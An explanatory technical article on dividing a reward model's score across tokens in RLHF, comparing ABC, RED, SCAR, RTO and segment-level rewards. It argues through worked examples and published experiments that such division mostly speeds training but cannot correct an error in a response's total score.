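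$$r_t^{\text{ABC}} = \beta\,\alpha_t R(y) + (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R(y)$$

where α_t is the token's weight and the last term pays part of the score at the end, as in ordinary RLHF. The mixing parameter β runs from 0 (all at the end) to 1 (all divided). Attention weights are never negative, so every share has the same sign as the total. If Sydney's response scores 0.9, ABC can give "Sydney" a small reward but not a penalty.

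RED, by Li and colleagues, uses prefix scores instead. It reads the reward model's output after each token and pays the change:

$$r_t^{\text{RED}} = \beta_c\bigl[R(y_{\le t}) - R(y_{\le t-1})\bigr] + (1-\beta_c)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R(y)$$

The reward model already computes an internal state for every token, so RED can get all the prefix scores in a single pass. Li and colleagues found that β_c = 1 worked well in most cases.

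Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, borrow a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. The players here are the N units of the response, which may be tokens, phrases or sentences. The method scores many incomplete versions of the response, with blanks in place of the missing units, and gives each unit its Shapley value:

$$SV_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{P}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

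Here 𝒫 is the set of all units and v(S) is the score of the response with only the units in S present. The formula averages how much the score rises when unit i is added, over every possible order of adding the units. Suppose "Sydney" alone scores 0.1, the polished phrase alone scores 0.6 and the two together score 0.9. "Sydney" adds 0.1 if it is added first and 0.3 if second, so its share is 0.2. The phrase adds 0.6 or 0.8, so its share is 0.7. The number of combinations doubles with each extra unit, so Cao and colleagues group the tokens of longer responses and use an approximation. They give each unit's share as a reward when the unit is complete, and a parameter α mixes the shares with the score at the end, as β does in ABC.

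With all of the score divided, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What a token or unit receives | Sum of the rewards | Can the share depend on later text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Its attention weight times the final score | R(y) | Yes |
| RED | The change in prefix score | R(y) − R(∅) | No |
| SCAR | Its average contribution over all orders | R(y) | Yes |

R(∅) is the reward model's score for the prompt with no response. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so the gap between Sydney and Canberra stays at 0.4 under all three methods. The best policy under a KL penalty also stays the same, because a constant added to every score cancels out. With the penalty weight τ at 0.1, that policy still answers Sydney 86% of the time.

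One version of ABC changes the total score. Chan and colleagues first define it by adding the attention shares to the ordinary final reward, which doubles every response's score. Doubling doesn't change the ranking, but it weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. With τ at 1, the fully trained policy's share of Sydney answers would rise from 14% to 20%. They introduced β partly to avoid inflating the score this way.

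### Why a penalty on "Sydney" does not change the answer

To follow RED through the example, suppose both responses now open with "The capital is". One continues with "Sydney" and a phrase about its radiant harbour, and the other with "Canberra" and a few plain words. The reward model scores the prompt alone at 0. The invented prefix scores, with the whole score divided, give these rewards:

| Segment | Sydney: score so far | Sydney: RED reward | Canberra: score so far | Canberra: RED reward |
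|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital is" | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| The city's name | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| The rest | 0.9 | +1.1 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Sum | | 0.9 | | 0.5 |

When an algorithm uses reward-to-go, RED's division leaves "Sydney" 0.4 ahead of "Canberra", the same gap as between the undivided scores. RED seems to locate the mistake, because it penalises "Sydney" and rewards "Canberra". But the policy generates the city before the rest of the response, so reward-to-go adds all the later rewards to the city's own. The totals are −0.3 + 1.1 = 0.8 for "Sydney" and 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for "Canberra".

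A heavier penalty wouldn't help, because the rewards for the rest of the response would rise by the same amount to bring the score back to 0.9. Reward-to-go is always the total minus the reward already assigned. RED has assigned the same 0.1 before the policy chooses either city, so subtracting it doesn't change which city has the higher reward-to-go. In Ng and colleagues' terms, RED's potential is the prefix score, set to zero for the finished response.

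Accurate information about the parts of a response can't correct an error in its total score if the total stays fixed. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, train a conversational agent to agree on practical plans, such as who should present to a client. After each turn, they ask the agent for a tentative plan, and a program checks it against facts that the agent may not know yet. The results set a potential, which is zero at the start and end, and each turn's reward is adjusted by the change in potential. In their example, potentials of 0.25 and 0.35 turn the rewards (0, 0, 1) into (0.25, 0.10, 0.65). The agent can now learn which turns made progress, but the conversation still earns a total of 1. If a judge had awarded that 1 by mistake, dividing it this way could not correct the mistake.

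Li and colleagues' proof that the best policy is unchanged doesn't depend on a formula in their appendix that appears to imply a different result. The formula gives the best policy under a KL penalty one token at a time, multiplying each token's starting probability by the exponential of that token's RED reward divided by the penalty weight. With a weight of 0.1, this would multiply the odds of Sydney by e⁻⁶ and nearly eliminate it, whereas the formula for whole responses multiplies the odds by e⁴. The token formula leaves out the rewards that follow each token, so it holds only when those rewards don't depend on which token is chosen. Li and colleagues use it in a side argument about methods that train directly on preference pairs.

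### How discounting can reverse the choice

With γ below 1, later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.5 per segment. The reward-to-go from the city's name becomes

$$\text{Sydney: } -0.3 + 0.5 \times 1.1 = 0.25 \qquad\qquad \text{Canberra: } 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.35$$

and the policy now learns to answer Canberra. The reversal happens whenever γ is below 0.6 per segment. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and "Canberra" wins by +0.3 to −0.3.

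It might look as if dividing the score has corrected the reward model after all. But discounting has replaced the objective with a different one. If φ₀ is the prefix score before the choice and φ₁ to φ_n are the scores after each remaining segment, the discounted sum is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\gamma^{k-1}(\varphi_k - \varphi_{k-1}) = -\varphi_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\gamma^{k-1}\varphi_k + \gamma^{n-1}\varphi_n$$

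Apart from φ₀, this is a weighted average of the scores of the finished response and its unfinished versions. In the example, each response has one unfinished version, ending after the city's name, which has the same weight as the finished one. The average of −0.2 and 0.9 for Sydney is 0.35, and the average of 0.4 and 0.5 for Canberra is 0.45. The new objective favours responses that score well before they are complete.

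Discounting can just as easily do harm. Suppose a response continues "not Sydney, as many people think, but Canberra", and the reward model gives it −0.2 after the mention of Sydney and, correctly, 0.9 at the end. An evasive response that calls the capital a fine city in the south-east scores 0.4 partway through and 0.5 at the end. These are the same numbers as before, so discounting now makes the policy prefer the evasive answer to the correct one. Discounting helps only if the reward model is more accurate about unfinished text than about finished text, and reward models mostly train on finished text.

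The theorem of Ng and colleagues covers discounting only if the extra reward also includes γ. With γ = 0.5, their formula gives "Sydney" 0.5 × (−0.2) − 0.1 = −0.2 and the rest of that response 1.1. The reward-to-go is then 0.35 for Sydney and 0.15 for Canberra. Without shaping, the discounted values are 0.45 and 0.25, so Sydney leads by 0.2 either way. Li and colleagues' proof uses the formula with γ, but their definition of RED leaves γ out. The two agree only when γ is 1, which is the value Li and colleagues use to calculate the total reward of a response. Cao and colleagues also set γ to 1.

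The same caution applies to learning rules that use only the immediate reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues justify some such rules when the redistribution is ideal, meaning that no further reward is expected after any action. RED doesn't meet that condition here, because "Sydney" receives an immediate reward of −0.3 and is followed by an expected reward of 1.1.

### When a token's share depends on later text

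ABC and SCAR preserve the total, so the argument from return-equivalence applies to them. Both papers also make the stronger claim that their rewards are a form of potential-based shaping. This is true only if the potential is a function of the text so far.

Chan and colleagues propose a potential equal to the final score multiplied by the attention weights of all tokens so far. Neither the final score nor the weights exist until the response is complete, so they assume greedy decoding, in which the policy always writes its most probable token. Each piece of text then has only one possible ending, which gives the potential a definite value. They add that averages could replace this assumption when the policy samples its tokens. But a learner has to compare the policy's usual token with alternatives, and an alternative leads to a different ending. The final score and all the weights can then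 change, including the weights of tokens already written, so the potentials no longer cancel.

A small case shows the consequence. It is an original calculation from ABC's formula and doesn't appear in the paper. Two responses share their first token and differ only in the second. One scores 1.0 and the other 0.8, and the reward model's attention falls differently on each:

| Second token | Total | Weight on first token | Weight on second token | First token's reward | Second token's reward |
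|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Worse | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

With β at 1, the second token's reward-to-go is 0.10 for the better response and 0.72 for the worse one, so a policy trained on reward-to-go learns the worse response. Rewards based on a genuine potential would not have this effect. If greedy decoding picks the better token, ABC's proposed potential is 0.9 after the first token, 1.0 after the better second token and 0.8 after the worse one. The potential therefore changes by +0.10 for the better token and −0.10 for the worse one, whereas ABC's rewards for them are +0.10 and +0.72.

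Reward-to-go ignores earlier rewards on the assumption that a token can't affect them, but under ABC it can. Choosing the better second token raises the first token's reward from 0.08 to 0.90, but the second token gets no credit for that. A learner that credits every token with the full return of the response isn't affected, because it compares returns of 1.0 and 0.8. RLOO and GRPO work this way when they compare whole-response totals. Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both trained with PPO, which normally uses reward-to-go.

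Assigning part of the score at the end reduces the problem. With mixing parameter β, the reward-to-go is 1 − 0.9β for the better response and 0.8 − 0.08β for the worse one, so the better response has the higher reward-to-go when β is below about 0.24.

Like discounting, this distortion could help by chance. Suppose ABC put 60% of the attention on the opening words of the Sydney response but only 10% on those of the Canberra response. The reward-to-go from the city's name would be 0.36 for Sydney and 0.45 for Canberra, and the policy would learn the right answer. But this depends only on how much attention goes to words the two responses share, and nothing makes that pattern likely to favour true answers.

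In the appendix to SCAR, Cao and colleagues set out to find a potential, but they instead prove that the divided and undivided rewards have the same total for every response. This shows that the same policies are best overall, but it doesn't establish potential-based shaping. In the earlier two-unit example, adding the polished phrase to "Sydney" raised the score from 0.1 to 0.9, a gain of 0.8. The phrase's share was only 0.7, and the remaining 0.1 went to "Sydney", which the policy had already written.

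This difference can also reverse a choice. When a response has two units, the second receives

$$SV_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(u_2) + R(y) - v(u_1)\bigr]$$

where v(u₁) and v(u₂) are the scores of each unit alone. If two responses share their first unit, the worse ending wins when its score alone beats the better ending's by more than the gap between the totals. Suppose the shared opening scores 0.5 alone and the totals are 1.0 and 0.8. If the better ending scores 0.2 alone and the worse one 0.6, their shares are 0.35 and 0.45. This could happen with an ending that makes sense only after the opening, set against a pleasant sentence that would suit any response. With SCAR's mixing parameter at 0.8, the value used for two of the paper's three tasks, the reward-to-go is 0.48 for the better response and 0.52 for the worse one. The order becomes correct when the parameter is below two-thirds.

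These cases disprove the general claim, but they don't show how often real reward models produce such patterns. Both methods raised the average reward-model score in their original papers' experiments, so reversals can't have outweighed the improvements there.

### Imperfect critics, clipping and early stopping

PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from the reward-to-go, so the effect of dividing the score depends on how accurate the critic is. With an exact critic, RED has no effect. For the policy that answers Sydney one time in ten, the correct predictions for RED's rewards are 0.44 before the city's name, 1.1 after "Sydney" and 0.1 after "Canberra". The advantage of "Sydney" is −0.3 + 1.1 − 0.44 = +0.36 and that of "Canberra" is 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.44 = −0.04, the same as with the undivided score. Li and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same for any potential when the values are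 exact. So if RED speeds up training with PPO, it must do so by changing the effect of the critic's errors.

Those errors can temporarily favour either answer. PPO implementations commonly estimate advantages with a parameter λ, which reduces the weight of later rewards and relies on the critic's predictions to compensate. If a new critic predicts zero everywhere, there is no compensation and λ acts as a discount. With λ at 0.5 per segment, the estimated advantages would be 0.25 for Sydney and 0.35 for Canberra, even though γ is 1. Kang and colleagues use λ = 0.95 per token, so with such a critic a reward ten tokens later would keep about 60% of its weight and one fifty tokens later about 8%. Early training could therefore push the policy towards Canberra. As the critic learned how much reward follows "Sydney", the push would weaken and then reverse.

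For ABC and SCAR, a better critic doesn't remove the distortion caused by later text. In the two-token case, if the policy is evenly split, an exact critic predicts a reward-to-go of 0.41 before the second token. The better token then has an advantage of −0.31 and the worse one +0.31, because the reward-to-go that the critic correctly predicts favours the worse response.

Clipping limits how fast these changes happen. PPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a set fraction since the policy generated the current batch of responses. Cao and colleagues and Kang and colleagues both set this fraction at 0.2. A token that starts at 10% would need about nine batches to reach 50%, however large its advantage. Kang and colleagues also clip the critic, which limits the change in its predictions to roughly 0.2 per batch. Starting from zero, a critic would need about five batches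 to reach the correct value of 0.9 after "Sydney" with the undivided score, and about six to reach 1.1 with RED. After "Canberra" it would need three batches with the undivided score and one with RED. Dividing the score therefore changes how long each of the critic's errors lasts, even when the correct advantages are identical.

The invariance proofs don't cover training that stops before the policy converges. If training ended while the critic still undervalued what follows "Sydney", the policy might answer Canberra more often under RED than under the undivided score, but more training on the same scores would remove this difference. Chan and colleagues note that gradient training may also settle in different local optima, so a dense reward could lead to a better or worse final policy in practice. They warn that optimising the score more effectively could increase overfitting to the reward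 model. Their experiments showed no increase, though they had not explored the question fully. A fair test of whether a division corrects errors would therefore compare the policies at the same reward-model score, or train both until they stop changing.

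## Learning scores for parts from judgements of whole responses

Developers can also retrain a reward model to score tokens or phrases, which can change a response's total score. Since the preference labels stay the same, any improvement must come from the assumptions built into the new model about how parts combine.

### Many part scores fit the same labels

A part-scoring model usually trains with the Bradley-Terry formula applied to sums:

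$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_t r(y_t) - \sum_t r(y'_t)\Bigr)$$

Suppose the annotators correctly prefer the Canberra response, and totals of 0.9 for Canberra and 0.5 for Sydney fit their choices. The model could reach 0.9 by giving "Canberra" 0.8 and the rest of the response 0.1, or by giving "Canberra" 0.1 and the rest 0.8. Both splits predict the same choices, so the labels provide no evidence for one over the other.

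In general, the model can add any number to one part's score and subtract it from the next without changing the total. If a part's score can depend on all the text before it, that number can differ for every opening, as a shaping potential can. A flexible enough model can also give any total to a response missing from the data. Splitting a score into parts therefore doesn't, by itself, constrain the model's scores for unlabelled responses.

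### What an assumption about structure adds

The situation changes if a part keeps the same score wherever it appears. Suppose a user asks for Australia's capital and its main language. Let A be "Canberra", C "Sydney", B "English" and D "Dutch". The labels fix three totals:

| | B: "English" | D: "Dutch" |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Canberra" | 3 | 1 |
| C: "Sydney" | 2 | no label |

If the parts add up, the fourth total follows from the other three:

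$$C + D = (A + D) + (C + B) - (A + B) = 1 + 2 - 3 = 0$$

An ordinary reward model might have given the doubly wrong answer, C + D, a score of 2.5 because it was fluently written. The additive model has to give it 0, so retraining on the same labels has corrected that total. These labels still don't determine the part scores. The scores for A, B, C and D could be either 1, 2, 0 and 0 or 11, −8, 10 and −10, since C + D is 0 in both cases.

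The same assumption causes errors when parts interact. Now let A be "It is true that", C "It is false that", B "Canberra is the capital" and D "Sydney is the capital". A + B is true and scores 3, while A + D and C + B are false and score 1 each. Additivity then gives C + D, "It is false that Sydney is the capital", a score of 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, the lowest of the four, although the statement is true. The model could avoid this by letting D's score depend on whether A or C came before it, but D's score after C would then be a new unknown, and the three labels would provide no information about it.

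Long reasoning is another case where parts interact, because one wrong step can make a whole proof invalid. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) considers a process of 100 steps, each correct 99% of the time. The step scores add up to 99 out of 100 on average, but all the steps are correct only 37% of the time.

### When whole-response labels are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that totals can be nearly as informative as step labels under certain conditions. In their setting, each step has a true reward that depends on the current state and the action taken, and each label is the sum of those rewards. The learner picks, from a set of candidate scoring functions, the one whose sums fit the labels best. If the true function is in the set, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

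$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here J(π) is the true average total of policy π, and Ĵ(π) is the average total that the learned scores predict. H is the number of steps, n is the number of labelled examples, and |𝓡| is the number of candidate functions. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

C measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest ratio, across all pairs of state and action, of how often the policy reaches a pair to how often it appears in the data. Suppose "Sydney" and "Dutch" each appear in 10% of the data, independently, while the policy always writes both. Both appear together in 1% of the data, so the ratio is 100 for whole responses and 10 for each part. With twenty such choices, the ratio would be 10²⁰ for whole responses and still 10 for each part.

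The hard part of the proof is that errors can cancel. A model could overrate every beginning and underrate every ending by the same amount and still get every total right. Jia and colleagues show that this can't hide large errors when the data often pass through the same state. Many different beginnings are then combined with many different endings, so if the errors in the beginnings varied much, some totals would be noticeably wrong. Only a constant shift between beginning and ending can go undetected, and it doesn't affect the totals of other combinations.

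The authors conclude that learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from step labels, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Under their bound, guaranteeing the same accuracy for a task ten times as long requires a thousand times as many examples. For preference labels, the bound has a further factor of V·e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 7 when V is 1 and about 110,000 when V is 5.

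The coverage condition is a more serious obstacle for language models. If the state is all the text so far, "Dutch" after "Sydney" and "Dutch" after "Canberra" are different cases, so C rises from 10 to 100 in the example and the advantage of scoring parts disappears. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models that add one token at a time, their condition essentially reduces to coverage of whole responses. The theorem helps most when different histories lead to the same state, as in some robotics tasks.

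The theorem also assumes that the labels are true totals, possibly with Bradley-Terry randomness, so it doesn't cover annotators who consistently overrate polish. The basic version needs data with good coverage of every policy that training might produce, but policies that exploit a reward model tend to generate responses unlike its training data. A version that penalises uncertain scores needs coverage only of the best policy.

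### Advantages as step rewards

Jia and colleagues also consider developers who can sample continuations from the middle of a response and check how they end. These developers can estimate each step's Q-value, which is the expected final reward after the step, and its advantage, which is the change in that expectation. The paper proves that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. Q-values don't always preserve the best policy, and in the paper's counterexample, the policy that maximises them falls short of the best by at least a third of the reward scale.

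The reason is that Q-values count the same expected success again at every step. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of solving a problem at the start, and the final reward is 1 for a correct answer:

| Response | Chance of success after each step | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambles, then answers wrongly | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Answers correctly at once | 0.9, 1 | 1.9 | +0.5 |

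Summing Q-values favours the rambling response because it has more steps with high Q-values. Summing advantages instead gives the final reward minus the starting chance of success, 0.5, because the intermediate values cancel.

This cancellation also means that advantages keep any error in the final reward, including the mistaken gap of 0.4 between Sydney and Canberra.

### When outcomes reveal little about steps

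Two works from 2026 reach less optimistic conclusions about outcome labels. Emadi, who studies inspection in factories as well as reasoning by language models, asks how many final results it takes to tell whether an early step was valid. Let Δ² measure how much a valid and an invalid step differ in their immediate effects, and let η be the largest fraction of that difference that survives each later step. A test based only on outcomes, with total error rate ε, then needs at least

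$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes, where H − t is the number of steps still to come. With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million outcomes can assess steps up to about 110 steps from the end. Doubling the data extends this by fewer than seven steps. With η = 0.7, a million outcomes reach back only about 32 steps.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues. Emadi notes that coverage gets exponentially worse with length in this setting, which breaks the theorem's condition. The goals also differ, because Jia and colleagues want a policy with a high average total, whereas Emadi wants to know whether a particular step was valid. If a mistake leaves almost no trace after later steps, it also has little effect on the outcome. Emadi's bound implies that a mistake 110 steps from the end changes the chance of success by less than 0.05 percentage points. Ignoring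 such a mistake does little harm when a policy is trained only for outcomes, but it may matter a great deal to a reader who needs every step to be valid.

The second work, a doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), *The Deterministic Horizon*, considers how to train a verifier, a model that judges whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. According to its theorem, training with outcome labels takes about H/ln H times as many examples as training with step labels, where H is the number of steps. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. But a 20-step chain has 20 step labels and only one outcome label, so training with step labels still takes about three times as many labels in total.

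The two error bounds in Guo's theorem differ only by a logarithm, so they don't imply this ratio by themselves. Better support comes from a measurement on competition mathematics problems averaging 14.3 steps, where outcome labels required 4.8 times as many examples, against a prediction of 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for mislabelled steps. Guo considers the result compatible with that of Jia and colleagues, since a polynomial upper limit allows a gap of this size.

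| Result | What the learner must find | Main assumption | Cost of having only outcome labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | A policy with a high total | The data cover each state and action well | At most polynomial in length |
| Emadi | Whether one step was valid | Later steps blur the effects of earlier ones | Exponential in distance from the end |
| Guo | A verifier of reasoning | Different reasoning can lead to the same answers | About H/ln H times as many examples |

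Guo's gap disappears when final answers reveal everything about the reasoning that produced them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for models that reason in writing before judging an outcome. It gives a lower bound on how much their reasoning must reveal about whether steps are correct. The bound is high when the model predicts outcomes accurately and the outcomes depend closely on the steps, but it weakens when that dependence is loose.

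Preference labels reflect qualities such as tone and length as well as accuracy, so they are only weak evidence of whether the word "Sydney" is an error.

### Token rewards from a preference-trained policy

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), by Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, gets its token scores from direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, by treating β log(π/π_ref) as a response's score. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so this score splits into token scores automatically. RTO first trains a DPO policy, then trains another policy with PPO on

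$$r_t = \beta_1 \log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

together with the usual KL penalty and, at the last token, the score of a small ordinary reward model.

These token scores are one of many sets that fit the labels. For an ideal DPO policy, each score equals the token's true reward plus the change in expected future value, so the scores add up to the response's total reward minus a constant for the prompt. If the labels imply the mistaken gap of 0.4, an ideal DPO policy with β = 0.1 raises the probability of "Sydney" from 10% to 86%. "Sydney" then gets 0.1 × ln(0.86/0.10) ≈ +0.215 and "Canberra" gets about −0.185, so the mistaken gap is still 0.4.

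Zhong and colleagues also argue that token rewards greatly reduce the number of responses a learner must try. With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of length H, finding the best response from whole-response rewards can take Aᴴ trials. With token rewards, A^(ξ+1) trials are enough if an ideal policy writes the best response with probability at least A^(−ξ). For a vocabulary of two tokens, responses of length twenty and a probability of one in eight, that is 16 trials instead of about a million.

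But this comparison assumes that the learner observes the true token rewards, which whole-response labels don't supply. A second theorem starts from preferences and assumes that each token's reward is a fixed linear function of known features. As in the additive example, this assumption lets a label on one response inform the scores of others. The guarantee still depends on how well the data cover the best policy.

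In the main experiments, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a stronger language model compares the trained model's answers with those of a reference model. The win rates below are adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Run | Source of the total | Where the policy receives it | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
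|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8-billion-parameter reward model | At the end | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| DDPO | DPO scores plus small reward model | At the end | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| Semi-RTO | Same as DDPO | DPO scores at sentence ends | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| RTO | Same as DDPO | DPO scores at every token | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| RS-PPO | Small reward model only | DPO scores at every token, cancelled at the end | 27.5% | 19.2% |

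RS-PPO is the most informative run about accuracy. It rewards each token with its DPO score but subtracts the sum of those scores at the last token, so the total equals the small reward model's score. It did about as well as RTO. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the DPO scores helped mainly by shaping the reward during training, and that changing the total helped little. DDPO used the new total without the dense rewards, and it scored better than PPO on one benchmark and worse on the other. RTO also matched PPO with about an eighth of the data, which is further evidence of faster learning.

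### Scoring segments

A token is often only a piece of a word, so its value can depend heavily on what follows. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores short phrases instead. A new segment begins wherever the starting model is unsure what comes next, measured by whether the entropy of its prediction exceeds a threshold (1.75 in most runs). The reward model scores each segment given the text before it, and is trained so that the average of these scores predicts the annotators' choices. During PPO, each segment's score is split evenly among its tokens.

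Yin and colleagues assume that a response's score is the average of its segments' scores, a choice they made after looking at examples from their data. Their PPO objective, however, sums the segment scores. Three segments scoring 0.5 each have a lower average than two scoring 0.7 each but a higher sum (1.5 against 1.4), so the policy can get more reward for a response that the reward model ranks lower. The team subtracts a typical score for each position in the response, which should reduce this incentive. Without that adjustment, responses were longer and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 31.1% to 19.6%.

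The main comparison used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Before this training it scored 18.9% on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and 25.1% on Arena-Hard.

| Reward model scores | Policy receives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole responses | One score at the end | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| Tokens | A score for each token | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| Segments | A score for each segment | 31.1% | 34.0% |
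| Segments | Their average, at the end | 27.2% | 30.9% |
| Whole responses | A score for each segment | 14.4% | 11.1% |

Segment rewards also beat the single score on two other starting models. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 18.7% to 30.4%. The policy in the last row of the table ended up worse than the model it started from, which shows that a reward model trained only to judge whole responses can score unfinished ones poorly.

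Both papers evaluate their reward models by the policies trained on them, not by how accurately the models rank held-out pairs of responses. The closest substitute for an accuracy test is the fourth row, where the policy receives the segment model's average score at the end of the response instead of the ordinary score. If learning segment scores had produced better scores for whole responses, this policy should have outperformed the one in the first row, but it did about the same. The gain appeared only when the policy received the segment scores separately. That gain can't be attributed to placement alone, because giving the scores separately also replaced their average with a sum.

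## Training runs that keep the reward model and change only the division

In the cleanest test, two policies are trained with only one difference, which is how the reward model's score is divided across each response. Both start from the same model and train with the same algorithm against the same reward model, and a given response earns the same total in both runs. Chan and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for ABC, Cao and colleagues for SCAR, and Li and colleagues for RED.

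The proofs show that both runs have the same best policy, so a better result from the dense run may only mean that it got closer to that policy in the training time available. If dividing the score had corrected an error, the responses would have improved in ways that the reward model's score doesn't reflect. Checking this requires a second judge, which in these papers is usually another language model. That model is also a proxy for what people want, and it may share the reward model's bias toward polished responses.

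### Gains on the reward model's own score

Chan and colleagues tested ABC on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model and ten runs per method. In the second, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. In the third, a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answered questions from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. They also tried a uniform division, which gives every token the same share and so carries no information about which words matter.

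Cao and colleagues tested SCAR on the same kinds of task with five random seeds. They used a smaller model for the summaries, Pythia-1B, and a reward model that ranked about 74% of held-out pairs correctly. The two teams' scores measure different things, because Chan's team averaged the score over all of training, while Cao's team measured it on test prompts afterwards.

| Method and task | Undivided score | Uniform division | ABC or SCAR |
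|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| ABC, summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| ABC, dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |
| SCAR, film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| SCAR, summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| SCAR, dialogue | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

Both methods beat the undivided score on every task, although ABC's lead on summaries is within the margin of error. On film reviews, ABC reached the best score of the undivided runs in fewer than half as many steps.

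The uniform column suggests how much of this depends on finding the right words. In ABC's dialogue experiment, uniform division achieved 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain, so most of the benefit came from spreading the score out at all. Chan's team also forced the film reviews to be longer, in stages from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. The longer the reviews, the more often the undivided runs failed, while every dense method stayed stable, including the uniform one. The undivided runs that didn't fail generally did as well as those on short reviews. (The team did not search for settings that might have rescued the failed runs.)

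A likely reason is that dense rewards make the critic easier to train. In the dialogue task, ABC greatly reduced the error in the critic's predictions. This fits the earlier result that a proper potential can affect PPO only through the critic's errors. However, ABC's own rewards can also distort the advantages.

The results for uniform division also suggest that details of training can matter about as much as the choice of division. In Chan's experiments, uniform division did worse than the undivided score on reviews and better on dialogue. Cao's team used Chan's code and found the opposite on both tasks. Different measures may explain part of this, as may settings such as the batch size, which was 16 reviews in one study and 128 in the other.

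Li and colleagues tested RED on three larger models, LLaMA-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On Nectar, a dataset of chat prompts, RED raised PPO's final score from 1.46 to 3.48 with LLaMA, from 3.97 to 5.63 with LLaMA3 and from 4.16 to 4.50 with Qwen2.5. On TL;DR, RED also raised the score with all three models, but with LLaMA it rose only from 0.218 to 0.222.

In the same experiments, ABC did worse than ordinary PPO. On Nectar it ended at −0.43 with LLaMA, where PPO reached 1.46. With LLaMA3 it ended at 2.48, slightly below the 2.51 the model scored before this training. Li's team suggests that attention weights misrepresent which tokens produced the score. The distortion described earlier, in which a token's share depends on later text, could also explain the result, and these runs can't distinguish the two explanations. They do show that training can do harm even when the total is kept fixed.

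Li's team reports RED's gains without error bars, but one of their checks suggests that error bars are needed. RED's total omits the reward model's score for the bare prompt, a constant that can't affect which policy is best. When Li's team restored that constant by spreading it evenly over the tokens, the score on training prompts hardly changed, from 3.345 to 3.339. The score on test prompts fell from 3.475 to 2.772, a drop equal to about a third of RED's lead over PPO. Either the constant strongly affects how training proceeds, or scores vary by a similar amount between repeated runs.

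Since the benefit is mostly speed, the time each step takes also matters. *S2T-RLHF* timed a PPO step on one machine at 11.7 seconds with the undivided score, 13.2 with ABC and 27.0 with SCAR, which has to score many incomplete versions of each response. Cao's team cut SCAR's GPU time for a thousand steps on TL;DR from 48 hours to 7 by dividing the score among phrases. SCAR then gained more reward per GPU hour than ABC did.

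Researchers have not agreed on the best way to divide a score. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) treats the division as another setting to tune. An inner loop trains a policy on a weighted mix of attribution scores, and an outer loop searches for better weights.

### What outside judges preferred

On the dialogue task, Chan and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0 to compare answers from ABC and the undivided run. Its judge preferred ABC's answer 69.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. They reported no such comparison for uniform division, which had almost matched ABC's reward, so the result doesn't show whether the attention weights contributed to this preference.

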